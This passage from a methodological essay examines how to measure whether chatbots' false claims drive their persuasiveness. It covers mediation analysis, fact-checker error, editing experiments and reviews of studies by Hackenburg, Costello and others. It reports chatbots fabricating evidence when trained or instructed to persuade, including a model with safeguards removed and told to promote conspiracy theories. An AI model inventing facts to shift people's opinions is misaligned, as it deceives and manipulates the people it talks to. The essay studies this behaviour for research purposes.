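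A more serious problem is that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when the mediator carries no effect for any individual, as Miles (2022) shows in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. Suppose training adds a false claim for half the listeners, who ignore it. The other half would move by 2 points if they heard a false claim, but neither model makes one to them, so the false claims change nobody's opinion. But if X does not distinguish the two halves, random draws from the trained model would give some of its false claims to the susceptible half, and the interventional indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points. Miles therefore warns against treating these effects as evidence of a mechanism, but accepts that they have other uses.

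The interventional effect may be useful to a developer because it predicts what would happen if the trained model fabricated at its old rate but without regard to the individual listener. It does not show that the false claims explain the gain from training, and it does not adjust for unmeasured confounders. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean household data, uses interventional effects because unmeasured disease severity probably affects both its mediator and its outcome. It states that the effects are still well defined then but do not adjust for severity.

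### Errors in the fact-checking

So far M has been the true number of false claims. In a study with thousands of conversations, M will usually be the number counted by an automated fact-checker, and the checker will make mistakes.

If the mistakes are random, and unrelated to the training, the true number of false claims or the listener's opinion, they bias the indirect effect towards zero. Say that training adds 3 false claims, each worth 0.2 points more than a true claim in its place, so that the indirect effect is 0.6. Random mistakes average out when we compare the two models, so we still find 3 additional false claims. But they blur the comparison between conversations, because some that seem to contain many false claims actually contain few. The estimated value of each false claim shrinks by the factor

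Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance among conversations with the same model. If the checker's mistakes vary as much as the true numbers do, the factor is one half. Each false claim then seems to be worth 0.1 points and the estimated indirect effect is 0.3. The missing 0.3 turns up in the direct effect, so the other changes from training get the credit.

The checker's mistakes may also depend on the training. A model trained to persuade might cite more obscure facts, which the checker could mark as false because it cannot find a source. If the checker wrongly flags two true claims in each of the trained model's conversations, training seems to add 5 false claims, and the estimated indirect effect rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The trained model's falsehoods might instead be harder to catch. If the checker missed three of them in each conversation, training would seem to add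 none, and the estimated indirect effect would be zero.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict when the checking mistakes are related to persuasion itself. A checker that tends to accept confident statements would find the fewest false claims in the conversations where confidence persuaded people most, which would make false claims appear to have no effect on persuasion, or even to reduce it. Mistakes in the claim count tend to have the opposite effect, because adjusting for a noisy count removes only part of the confounding, and some of the persuasion produced by true claims is still attributed to the false claims around them.

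Errors in fact-checking therefore do not always make an estimate conservative. Researchers could have people check a random sample of claims from each model, including claims the software accepted, and estimate the software's error rates separately for each model.

### How much confounding would it take?

Since the data cannot show whether the second half of sequential ignorability is true, Imai and colleagues propose a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how far the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. The analysis uses the two straight-line equations for M and Y from the product-of-coefficients method. Each equation has an error term for everything it leaves out, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Under sequential ignorability, ρ is zero. If persuadable listeners hear more false claims and also change their minds more, ρ is positive.

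For a given ρ, the indirect effect is

α × (σ_Y / σ_M) × [ρ̃ − ρ √((1 − ρ̃²) / (1 − ρ²))]

As before, α is the number of false claims that training adds. Among people who met the same model, the opinion change has standard deviation σ_Y, the number of false claims has standard deviation σ_M, and the correlation between the two is ρ̃. Researchers can estimate all of these quantities from the data and then try different values of ρ. At ρ = 0 the formula gives the usual product αγ. The indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ = ρ̃.

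Here is an invented persuasion study with α = 3, σ_M = 2, σ_Y = 10 and ρ̃ = 0.1:

| ρ | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −1.55 |

A correlation of 0.1 is small. Imai and colleagues show that ρ² equals the share of the mediator's unexplained variation that a confounder accounts for, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. A confounder that accounted for a tenth of each would be enough to eliminate the effect. People's opinions change for many reasons unrelated to false claims, so ρ̃ may well be low in real studies too, and their estimates may be just as sensitive to confounding.

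The method gave a more reassuring result for a 1997 experiment on how news coverage affects political tolerance. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Assuming sequential ignorability, Imai and colleagues attributed 0.51 points of this drop to greater concern about public order. The indirect effect would stay negative unless ρ were below −0.68. The most obvious confounder, political ideology, probably pushed ρ upward, because conservatives tended to care more about public order and were sometimes more sympathetic to the Klan.

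In chatbot studies, however, obscure topics and talkative, agreeable listeners could each increase both false claims and opinion change. This would make ρ positive and exaggerate a positive indirect effect.

The analysis covers only confounders that existed before the treatment, so it does not help with claim count or listeners' replies. Imai and colleagues also prove that, without the second half of sequential ignorability, the same data are compatible with any ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size. Researchers must therefore use outside knowledge to choose plausible values of ρ.

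### Several mediators, and tests of the assumptions

Another option is to treat the troublesome variable as a mediator too. If training raises the claim count, and a higher count leads to more false claims, then claim count comes first in the causal chain. Pearl shows that in a chain like this, with no other confounding, researchers can estimate the effect through the first mediator but not the effect through the second. They could estimate how much of the gain comes from making more claims, including any false ones that result, but not how much comes from false claims in particular.

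This requires knowing which of the two mediators causes the other. Pearl notes that if they were merely correlated, with neither causing the other, researchers couldn't estimate either effect. With chatbots, the causal order is unclear. A model might make more false claims because it makes more claims overall, or it might reach a high count by inventing some of them.

Imai and Yamamoto (2013), summarized in the comment by Imai and colleagues, offer a sensitivity analysis for ordered mediators. The analysis shows how the indirect effect changes as the interaction between treatment and mediator varies more from person to person.

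Post-training resembles what computer scientists call a "fat hand", an intervention that changes many variables at once. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (Yin and Hong, 2019) addresses this problem for Etsy, an online marketplace. When Etsy changes its product recommendations, shoppers also behave differently on hundreds of other pages, and measuring all of that behaviour would be impractical. Yin and Hong define generalized direct and indirect effects that allow for unmeasured mediators before and after the one of interest, and prove that two linear regressions can estimate these effects. The proof assumes that all the relationships are linear, including those with the unmeasured mediators, and that a broader version of sequential ignorability holds. Applying this method to chatbots would mean making assumptions about tone, confidence and organization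 without measuring any of them.

Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, try to reconstruct unmeasured confounders from *proxies*, measured variables that reflect them imperfectly. A listener's typing speed or reply length might serve as a proxy for interest. A neural network infers the confounder from the proxies, treatment, mediator and outcome, and the analysis then adjusts for it. This replaces sequential ignorability with the assumption that the proxies contain enough information for the network to recover the confounder. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, and they acknowledge that an approximate reconstruction is a weak basis for firm causal conclusions.

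*Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2024) shows how to test part of sequential ignorability with *instruments*, variables that affect the treatment or the mediator but have no other connection to the outcome. Suppose something random made a chatbot more likely to state falsehoods and changed nothing else. If sequential ignorability holds, this random influence should be unrelated to the opinion change among conversations with the same model, the same covariates and the same number of false claims. But if persuadable listeners also tend to hear more false claims, the two will be related. Someone who heard three false claims without the random influence was probably more persuadable than someone who heard three with it, so their opinion will have moved further.

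The test needs separate instruments for the treatment and the mediator, and it assumes that no two causal paths cancel exactly. In simulations it performed well with several thousand observations or more. A failed test may mean either that the false claims were confounded or that the instrument was faulty. It would be hard to find an influence that changes a chatbot's false claims and nothing else.

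When Huber and colleagues applied the test to job-training programmes in Slovakia, it did not reject the assumptions. The natural effects are still uncertain, because they also depend on the cross-world condition, which no data can check. Huber and colleagues expect that violations of this condition would usually come with violations of the testable ones, but this is a judgement about which violations are plausible.

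## How can an experiment change the false claims and nothing else?

Researchers could edit a chatbot's text before anyone reads it and randomly choose who sees the false claims, instead of adjusting for other differences between conversations.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, explain why the "causal chain" approach can fail. This approach uses one experiment to show that training increases false claims and another to show that false claims change opinions. Suppose training adds a false claim for half of all listeners, and the claim moves each of them by 2 points. A false claim would move the other half by −2 points, but neither model makes one to them. The false claims therefore add 0.5 × 2 = 1 point to the average gain. But an experimenter who gives false claims to listeners at random will find an average effect of zero and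 wrongly conclude that the false claims add nothing.

### Four designs

Imai and colleagues propose designs that combine the two experiments. In the *parallel design*, researchers split people at random into two groups. In one group they randomize only the model, and false claims arise naturally. In the other they randomize both the model and whether the conversation contains a false claim. If training in the example also adds 3 points directly, the gain from training is 4 points in the natural group and 3 in the group with assigned claims. The difference of 1 point is the correct indirect effect.

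This subtraction works only if training does not change how any individual responds to a false claim, and it is not enough for the responses to match on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the average responses match, but the method gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. Researchers can check the averages in the second group but not the individual responses.

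Without this assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on a study of 266 people in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration. In the simulation, the true indirect effect through anxiety under the treatment was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. Randomizing only the story would place it between −0.18 and 0.83, which leaves its sign unknown, while the parallel design would place it between 0.09 and 0.69, which shows that it is positive.

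In the *crossover design*, each person takes part twice. Researchers first assign each person a model at random and record the false claims and the opinion change. They then switch the person to the other model and set the false claims to their first-round value. People who started with the untrained model therefore supply Y(1, M(0)), which researchers cannot observe in an ordinary experiment. This identifies the natural effects exactly, even if training and false claims interact. But it assumes that the first round does not affect the second, and that assumption fails if the first round has already changed a listener's mind about, for example, prison sentences.

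Imai and colleagues suggest a way around this, based on an experiment in which economists sent employers invented résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Researchers could instead take the real résumés of African American applicants, change only the name on some copies, and send each employer one version, chosen at random.

This variant suits text from language models. The trained and untrained models can each write a message from the same prompt, and if people only read the message, nothing about the reader can affect its contents. Researchers then know both M(0) and M(1) for every prompt. They can edit the trained model's message until it contains only as many false claims as the untrained model's, then show it to new readers. The average result estimates E[Y(1, M(0))] without the cross-world assumption, as long as the editing has no effect of its own.

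Sometimes researchers can influence a mediator but not set it. In the *parallel encouragement design*, they randomly push it up, push it down or leave it alone. Imai and colleagues give the example of asking people to write about a frightening event to make them more anxious. With a chatbot, the push could be an instruction to use only verified facts. The design gives a range for the indirect effect among "compliers", the cases in which the push would change the mediator. It assumes that the push never moves the mediator in the opposite direction, but a chatbot told to be accurate might cite more figures and invent some of them.

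The *crossover encouragement design* switches each person to the other treatment and encourages a random subset to keep their first-round value of the mediator.

| Design | What researchers randomize | What they learn about the indirect effect | Assumptions besides a clean manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The model, and in one group also the false claims | A range, or an exact value if there is no interaction | No interaction for any individual (for an exact value) |
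| Crossover | Which model each person meets first | An exact value | No carry-over |
| Parallel encouragement | The model, and in one group also the encouragement | A range, for compliers | No backfiring |
| Crossover encouragement | Which model comes first, and who gets encouragement | An exact value for people whom the encouragement sways, if the mediator and outcome are yes-or-no | No carry-over, no backfiring |

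### The exclusion restriction and its critics

All four designs require that the manipulation affect the outcome only through the mediator it is meant to change, an assumption called the *exclusion restriction*. Y(t, m, d) must be the same for every *d*, where *d* indicates whether the false claims arose naturally or an experimenter set them. Imai and colleagues note that without this assumption, the second experiment provides no information about mechanisms.

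Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argued that even experiments cannot overcome some threats to mediation analysis. In a comment printed with the 2013 paper, Bullock and Green doubted that any design would let social scientists estimate direct and indirect effects convincingly. Mediators in social science are often beliefs or feelings, which researchers cannot observe directly and can rarely change one at a time. Bullock and Green would rather estimate the effects of the treatment and of changes in the mediator, and leave the indirect effect until more is known. Another commenter, David Draper, pointed out that a man who chooses to take a contraceptive pill may behave differently from one assigned to take it in an experiment.

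Imai and colleagues replied that most research in medicine and social science relies on some untestable assumption. They thought it was better to use ranges and sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a conclusion depends on the assumptions than to give up on a question scientists want to answer.

Part of the criticism is weaker for chatbots, because their false claims are in the text, where researchers can count and edit them without manipulating anyone's state of mind. Fabrizia Mealli, another commenter, found the designs most convincing in cases like the résumés, where the manipulation does not involve people directly. It is harder to change a false claim without changing anything else about the text.

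### The eliminated effect

Researchers can also estimate a less ambitious quantity, the *eliminated effect*, which is the part of the total effect that disappears when the mediator is fixed. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, calculate it by subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect. They asked people to evaluate US Supreme Court nominees, and varied the nominee's race and whether the description mentioned a political party. Most of the effect of race disappeared when people knew the party, which suggests that respondents had been using race to guess the party.

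Estimating the eliminated effect requires randomization and the exclusion restriction, but not the absence of interaction. But this effect combines the natural indirect effect with an interaction. In the first worked example, banning all false claims cut the gain from training by 1 point. This eliminated effect is the sum of a natural indirect effect of 0.8 and an interaction of 0.2.

If every conversation contained a false claim, training would still add the full 4 points. The eliminated effect would be zero, because an interaction of −0.8 would cancel the indirect effect. Researchers therefore have to state the value at which they fixed the mediator. The obvious choice here is no false claims, which also avoids having to add falsehoods to messages.

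### Six versions of a message

A full experiment on false claims could use text from two models, one trained and one untrained, and treat each model's text in three ways. Editors would leave the false claims alone, replace them with true ones, or delete them. Each reader would see one version, chosen at random.

Suppose again that the untrained model makes 10 claims, 1 of them false, and the trained model makes 20, 4 of them false. Suppose also that a true claim adds 0.3 points and a false one 0.5. The average opinion changes would be:

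| | Left alone | False claims replaced | False claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Trained model | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Different contrasts between these six averages estimate different effects:

| Contrast | Effect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained minus untrained, left alone | Total effect of training | 3.6 |
| Trained minus untrained, replaced | Controlled direct effect, with true claims instead | 3.0 |
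| Trained minus untrained, deleted | Controlled direct effect, with no claims instead | 2.1 |
| 3.6 − 3.0 | Eliminated effect under replacement | 0.6 |
| 3.6 − 2.1 | Eliminated effect under deletion | 1.5 |
| Trained model, left alone minus replaced | What its false claims add compared with true ones | 0.8 |
| Trained model, left alone minus deleted | What its false claims add compared with no claims | 2.0 |

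Measuring the natural indirect effect requires a seventh version of the message, in which editors replace three of the trained model's false claims and leave one, because the untrained model makes one. That message would move readers by 6.2 points, so the natural indirect effect under replacement is 0.6. It equals the eliminated effect here only because a false claim moves readers by the same amount in both models' messages.

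A replacement for a false claim should match it in length, tone, specificity and position, and should support the same side. Replacement keeps the number of claims the same, while deletion lowers it and usually shortens the text. Editors could restore the length with a sentence that makes no checkable claim, but then they would be comparing a false claim with padding. It is probably best to pad only some of the deletions and see whether the padding matters.

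### Placebo edits

Editing can make a message worse, for instance by breaking the link between two sentences. To measure this effect, editors can also replace *true* claims with other true claims, making the same number of edits in each message. If these placebo edits lower the trained model's result from 6.8 to 6.5 points, and replacing the false claims lowers it to 5.7, then editing itself lowers the result by 0.3 points and removing the falsehoods lowers it by another 0.8.

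The experiment needs placebo edits for both models. The trained model's messages contain more false claims and so need more edits. Without placebos, any loss caused by the additional editing itself would look like part of the eliminated effect. The editors should also work from a list of claims and fact-checked substitutes that does not show which original claims are false.

An experiment that deletes false claims can also have a placebo, which is to delete true claims instead. In the example, deleting four true claims from the trained model's message lowers its effect to 5.6 points, while deleting the four false ones lowers it to 4.8. The difference is again 0.8 points, which is the contribution of falsity, and this method doesn't require true substitutes for the false claims. But it works only if the deleted true claims resemble the false ones in everything except their truth.

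### What an edit can get wrong

Some false claims have no true substitute. If a chatbot invents a study because every real one contradicts its case, no editor can replace it with a real study that supports that case. Editors should therefore look for substitutes before assigning participants to versions, record how often they find none, and report those claims separately. Leaving them out would probably make falsehoods look less useful than they are, because false claims may help a chatbot's case most when the facts contradict it.

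Even a good substitute may be less specific or less surprising than the false claim it replaces. Before the experiment, raters who do not know which claims are false can score both claims for specificity, confidence and surprise. Editors can also write several substitutes for each false claim, so that researchers can test whether the more surprising ones are more persuasive.

Whether to hold surprise fixed depends on the question. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) suggests a rule. Features that could stay the same when the treatment changes are possible confounders, while features that must change with it are part of the treatment. For example, nobody can change a passage's ideology without changing its rhetoric and content. Here the treatment is falsity, so researchers should match true and false claims on surprise if an equally surprising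 truth is available. If only a falsehood could be that surprising, surprise is part of the treatment.

In a live conversation, changing a claim in the chatbot's second reply may also change how the listener responds and which false claims the chatbot makes later. Using single written messages avoids this, but people may respond to them differently than to a conversation. Software could instead check every draft reply in a live conversation and replace false claims before sending it. This would measure the effect of keeping the whole conversation free of false claims, including any change in what the listener says. The comparison group would need placebo edits and the same delay before each reply. Alternatively, the software could edit only one reply, which would measure all the effects of a single false claim. With either design, researchers should compare the number of turns, questions and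 later claims between groups to see how far the conversations diverged.

Finally, a corrected message keeps an argument built around the original claim, whereas a model that never made the mistake might have chosen another argument. Researchers can check whether this matters by having the trained model write, say, fifty messages on each topic. Some will contain no false claims by chance, and these should shift readers' views about as much as the corrected messages do. Richardson and Robins, in another comment on the 2013 paper, describe a similar comparison, between outcomes when the mediator arose naturally and when an experimenter set it. A difference would be hard to interpret, since the error-free messages might be unusual in other ways. For a developer who plans to filter a chatbot's replies, the corrected message is still the right one to study.

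### How many people the experiment needs

The effects in question are small compared with the ordinary variation between people. To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of opinion change after adjusting for what researchers measured beforehand. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 15 points and δ is 1 point, each group needs about 3,530 people, and the six versions together need about 21,200.

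Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. If falsity accounted for a fifth of the 2.32-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, or 0.46 points, detecting it would take about 16,400 people in each group. An eliminated effect is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences and has twice the variance. Detecting a 1-point eliminated effect takes about 7,060 people in each of four groups, and detecting the 0.6-point effect in the example takes about 19,600 in each.

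A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Even with 3,530 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would not rule out that falsity adds half a point.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by giving each person several messages on unrelated issues. With four messages each, they would need roughly a quarter as many people, provided that one message does not affect the response to the next. They also need many different messages, because if all 3,530 people in a group read the same edited text, the experiment measures the effect of that edit, which may not generalize to other false claims.

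### Using text that nobody has edited

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they studied which parts of a text change people's minds. In 2016, Fong and Grimmer had 1,886 voters each rate up to four politicians' biographies, drawn at random from 1,246 on Wikipedia. They used a statistical model to find ten recurring features in the biographies and estimated how each was related to the ratings. But biographies that mention military service also differ from the others in length, education and family details, so assigning biographies at random did not isolate the effect of military service.

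*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) uses a language model to adjust for such differences. Imai and Nakamura have an open model write new texts or repeat existing ones word for word, and record the numbers it computes internally. A second neural network condenses these numbers into a summary of everything in the text, other than the feature of interest, that predicts the ratings. Researchers can then compare texts that have similar summaries but differ in that feature. When Imai and Nakamura reanalysed the biographies, military service raised ratings by 4.9 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two earlier methods gave −4.3 and an implausible 45.7.

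Human fact-checkers would still have to mark the false claims in a chatbot's messages. But the method could then adjust for tone, organization and specificity without anyone having to list or measure them, and without the side effects of editing.

The method assumes what Imai and Nakamura call *separability*, meaning that the feature can change while the rest of the text stays the same. In their simulations, every method they tried did badly when the feature overlapped heavily with the confounders. If nearly all of a chatbot's invented statistics are more precise than its true ones, there will be few precise true statistics to compare them with. One warning sign is that the summary predicts almost perfectly which texts contain the feature. Editors could then write the missing comparison texts. Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a model alter only the feature, collecting new ratings,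 and checking that the two estimates agree.

Researchers can also vary the texts from the start. For a later experiment on US support for protesters in Hong Kong, Fong and Grimmer wrote many versions of each argument and combined two or three arguments at random, which allowed more than 500,000 possible texts. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed the data sentence by sentence and found that the effect of mentioning an American commitment to Hong Kong depended on where the mention appeared in the text. The effect of a false claim could also depend on its position, so a placebo edit should appear at about the same point in the message as the edit it is meant to match.

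*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) presents a method that searches for the feature of a text with the largest effect on the outcome, rather than testing a feature chosen in advance. Researchers first specify which parts of the text must stay the same. If applied to persuasive messages, the method might show that specificity matters more than falsity. Editors would then know that their substitutes most need to match the false claims in specificity.

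All these methods are easiest to defend when researchers assign finished texts to readers at random. In a live conversation, adjusting for features of the text does not remove the influence of how easily the listener is persuaded.

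## What have experiments on people found about chatbots' false claims?

In the largest experiments on persuasive chatbots, researchers changed the chatbot, its instructions or its speed, then counted the false claims and measured how far people's opinions moved. Editing individual claims, which these experiments did not do, would have isolated the effect of the false claims better, but thousands of people took part.

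The running example comes from the biggest of these projects, which Hackenburg and colleagues later published in *Science*. Its three studies, with 76,977 UK adults, used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. On 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. But those messages all came from one version of GPT-4o without persuasion training, so the comparison does not show how reliable the scores are for replies that a reward model has selected.

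Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting replies with a reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points, from a base of 7.3, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Similarly, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

The trade-off was very uneven, though. To explain the whole gain from the reward model, each point of lost accuracy would have to add 1.05 points of persuasion. At that rate, the newer GPT-4o should have gained about 13 points. Fine-tuning the open models on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points, which should have lowered their persuasiveness by about 5 points. Instead, it rose by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points.

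### The by-product hypothesis

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims are a by-product of chatbots persuading people by making many factual claims. On this hypothesis, a larger share of the claims is false when there are more of them, but their falsity does not make them more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that the chatbots may run out of reliable facts, as GPT-4o seemed to when it wrote longer biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study.

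The experiments randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or present facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts was the most persuasive, and across all eight, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When told to present facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. So only about half of the roughly 15 additional claims were accurate, as we would expect if the model was running out of facts.

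But the number of claims doesn't fully explain how far chatbots moved opinions. In the third study of the *Science* paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots told to stress that other people agreed made about 12 claims per conversation, according to the supplement. Those given only a basic instruction to be persuasive made about 4, yet moved opinions 0.91 points further. The reward model also added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. Most of its gain probably came from something else, and falsity is one candidate.

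Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression to test whether false claims persuade better than true ones. For every combination of model, training and instruction, they calculated the average opinion change, number of inaccurate claims and total number of claims. If false claims persuade better, combinations with more of them should be more persuasive than others with the same total. They found no significant effect of this kind in any of the three studies.

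Holding the total fixed means that this compares false claims with the true claims they replace. Using averages helps because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, so easily persuaded people should not be concentrated where false claims are common. Averaging also mostly cancels out random errors in the fact-checking.

However, the models differ in skill. Among the open models given the same training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. If small models argue badly and also make more mistakes, the regression will make false claims look less useful than they are. The number of inaccurate claims also tends to rise with the total number of claims, which makes their effects hard to separate, so a coefficient can be large without being statistically significant.

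### Instructing a chatbot to fabricate

In the second study, some participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, that was explicitly instructed to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary instruction to present facts. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157).

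Hackenburg and colleagues count this as evidence for the by-product hypothesis, but the instruction added few false claims. Conversations with the ordinary instruction averaged about 9 claims, so an increase of 2.51 points amounts to one more false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if a false claim moved listeners by a full point more than a true one, which is over three times what an average claim adds, the instruction would have raised persuasion by only 0.23 points, well within the margin of error of about 1 point.

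Hackenburg and colleagues don't calculate how large a persuasive benefit of falsehood their result leaves possible, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.52 points for persuasion and 0.91 for inaccuracy. Dividing the change in persuasion by the change in inaccuracy gives −0.29 points of persuasion per point of inaccuracy. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the 95% range is about −1.3 to 0.12. At the top of this range, the 2.22 points of accuracy lost with the reward model would have added 0.27 points of persuasion, or 12% of the reward model's gain in persuasion.

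This limit rests on the doubtful assumption that each point of inaccuracy has the same effect, whether it comes from the reward model's replies or the fabricating Llama's. The reward model chose the most promising drafts, and false claims in those drafts may persuade better than ones that a model invents on command.

The estimate also relies on the exclusion restriction, which here means that the instruction affected persuasion only by making more claims false. But an instruction to fabricate might also lead a model to leave out good evidence or argue less coherently. The limit is very sensitive to such side effects.

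| Persuasion lost to side effects | Upper limit per point of inaccuracy | Most that inaccuracy could explain of the 2.32-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 points | 0.3 points (12%) |
| 0.5 points | 0.40 points | 0.9 points (39%) |
| 1 point | 0.81 points | 1.8 points (78%) |

Since persuasion did fall by 0.73 points, a side effect of this size is not far-fetched.

The fine-tuned models allow a similar check with a larger change in accuracy. If inaccuracy persuades people, these models should have become less persuasive when their accuracy rose by 4.89 points. The 95% interval for the change in persuasion runs from −0.17 to 0.69 points, so each point of inaccuracy would add at most about 0.04 points of persuasion. But the training was meant to make the models more persuasive in other ways, which could have hidden a loss of persuasion from the higher accuracy.

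### Do listeners care whether a claim is true?

Later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, changed the number of claims much more. Chatbots competed with human persuaders, including elite debaters, on ten UK policy issues, and moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then made some chatbots match the debaters' pace, about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points. At that pace, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

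Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Leaving false claims out of the count lowered that figure to 75%, but it should have risen if only true claims persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

False claims may therefore help by adding to the number of claims, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that had 16 true claims and invented 4 more. Calling them a by-product would then be only partly right, because although their *falsity* contributes nothing, they are instrumental falsehoods by the deletion comparison.

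The evidence for this is mostly correlational. The researchers randomized the limit on pace, but the limit made messages shorter and slower as well as reducing the number of claims, so listeners also had more time to think of objections. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same model, claims predicted persuasion better, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the effect. But there were only 13 groups, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference between 89% and 75%.

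It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular listener, or the number alone may make a case look strong. Invented claims should work as well as real ones if the number alone matters, but they could work better if a single convincing claim matters, because a chatbot can tailor them to the listener.

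Listeners in these experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. They were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (r = 0.05).

Feedback can help people distrust a chatbot that argues for wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked people questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with an assistant. Some people got a helpful assistant, which always argued for the right answer, and others got an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and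 the unhelpful one 48%.

In the first experiment, the researchers told the unhelpful assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. People who received feedback could tell that it was often wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely.

These experiments compare true and false *conclusions* rather than true and false claims. An argument for a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements, and one human adviser persuaded someone of the right answer with mistaken reasoning. The questions were also hard. In the first experiment, people initially answered 49% correctly, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them spot mistakes. Arguments for true answers did have an advantage when people were already confident in their own answer.

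Still, the effect of feedback suggests that false claims will be less persuasive than true ones when listeners soon learn the truth. People seldom get such feedback on political arguments.

### Instructing a chatbot to tell the truth

Conspiracy theories are harder to argue for truthfully, because there is less true evidence to use. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false.

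The first study used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both studies, the model had permission to lie and invent evidence. The third used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Study | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | False claims when arguing against it | Fall in belief |
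|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 11.8% | 12.1 points |
| 2. Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| 3. Truth instruction | 5.9% | 4.55 points | 4.0% | 11.0 points |

The average accuracy of the pro-conspiracy claims rose from 67.5 out of 100 in the second study to 85.6 in the third. (An earlier version of the paper gave these figures as 77 and 90, and the rise in belief with the truth instruction as 4.83 points.) The number of relevant claims per conversation, averaged over both sides, fell only from 12.6 to 12.0, so making fewer claims probably doesn't explain why the truthful chatbot was less persuasive.

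False claims appeared much more persuasive here than true ones, but this may be partly because the instruction also changed how often GPT-4o argued for the theory. It tried to do so in only 85% of the conversations, down from 97%. In the rest it often ended up arguing against the theory, and the earlier version of the paper reports that these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

In the earlier version, Costello and colleagues also reported that the instruction reduced the chatbot's effect even when it did argue for the theory, by 67% compared with the second study and 58% compared with the first. In the latest version, they correct this to say that the chatbot retained 64% and 57% of the effect. The averages support the correction. If 15% of the conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and belief rose by 4.55 points overall, the other 85% must have raised it by about 7.8 points,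 which is roughly two thirds of 11.9. So a little under half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 occurred in conversations where the chatbot still argued for the theory, and the rest in conversations where it didn't.

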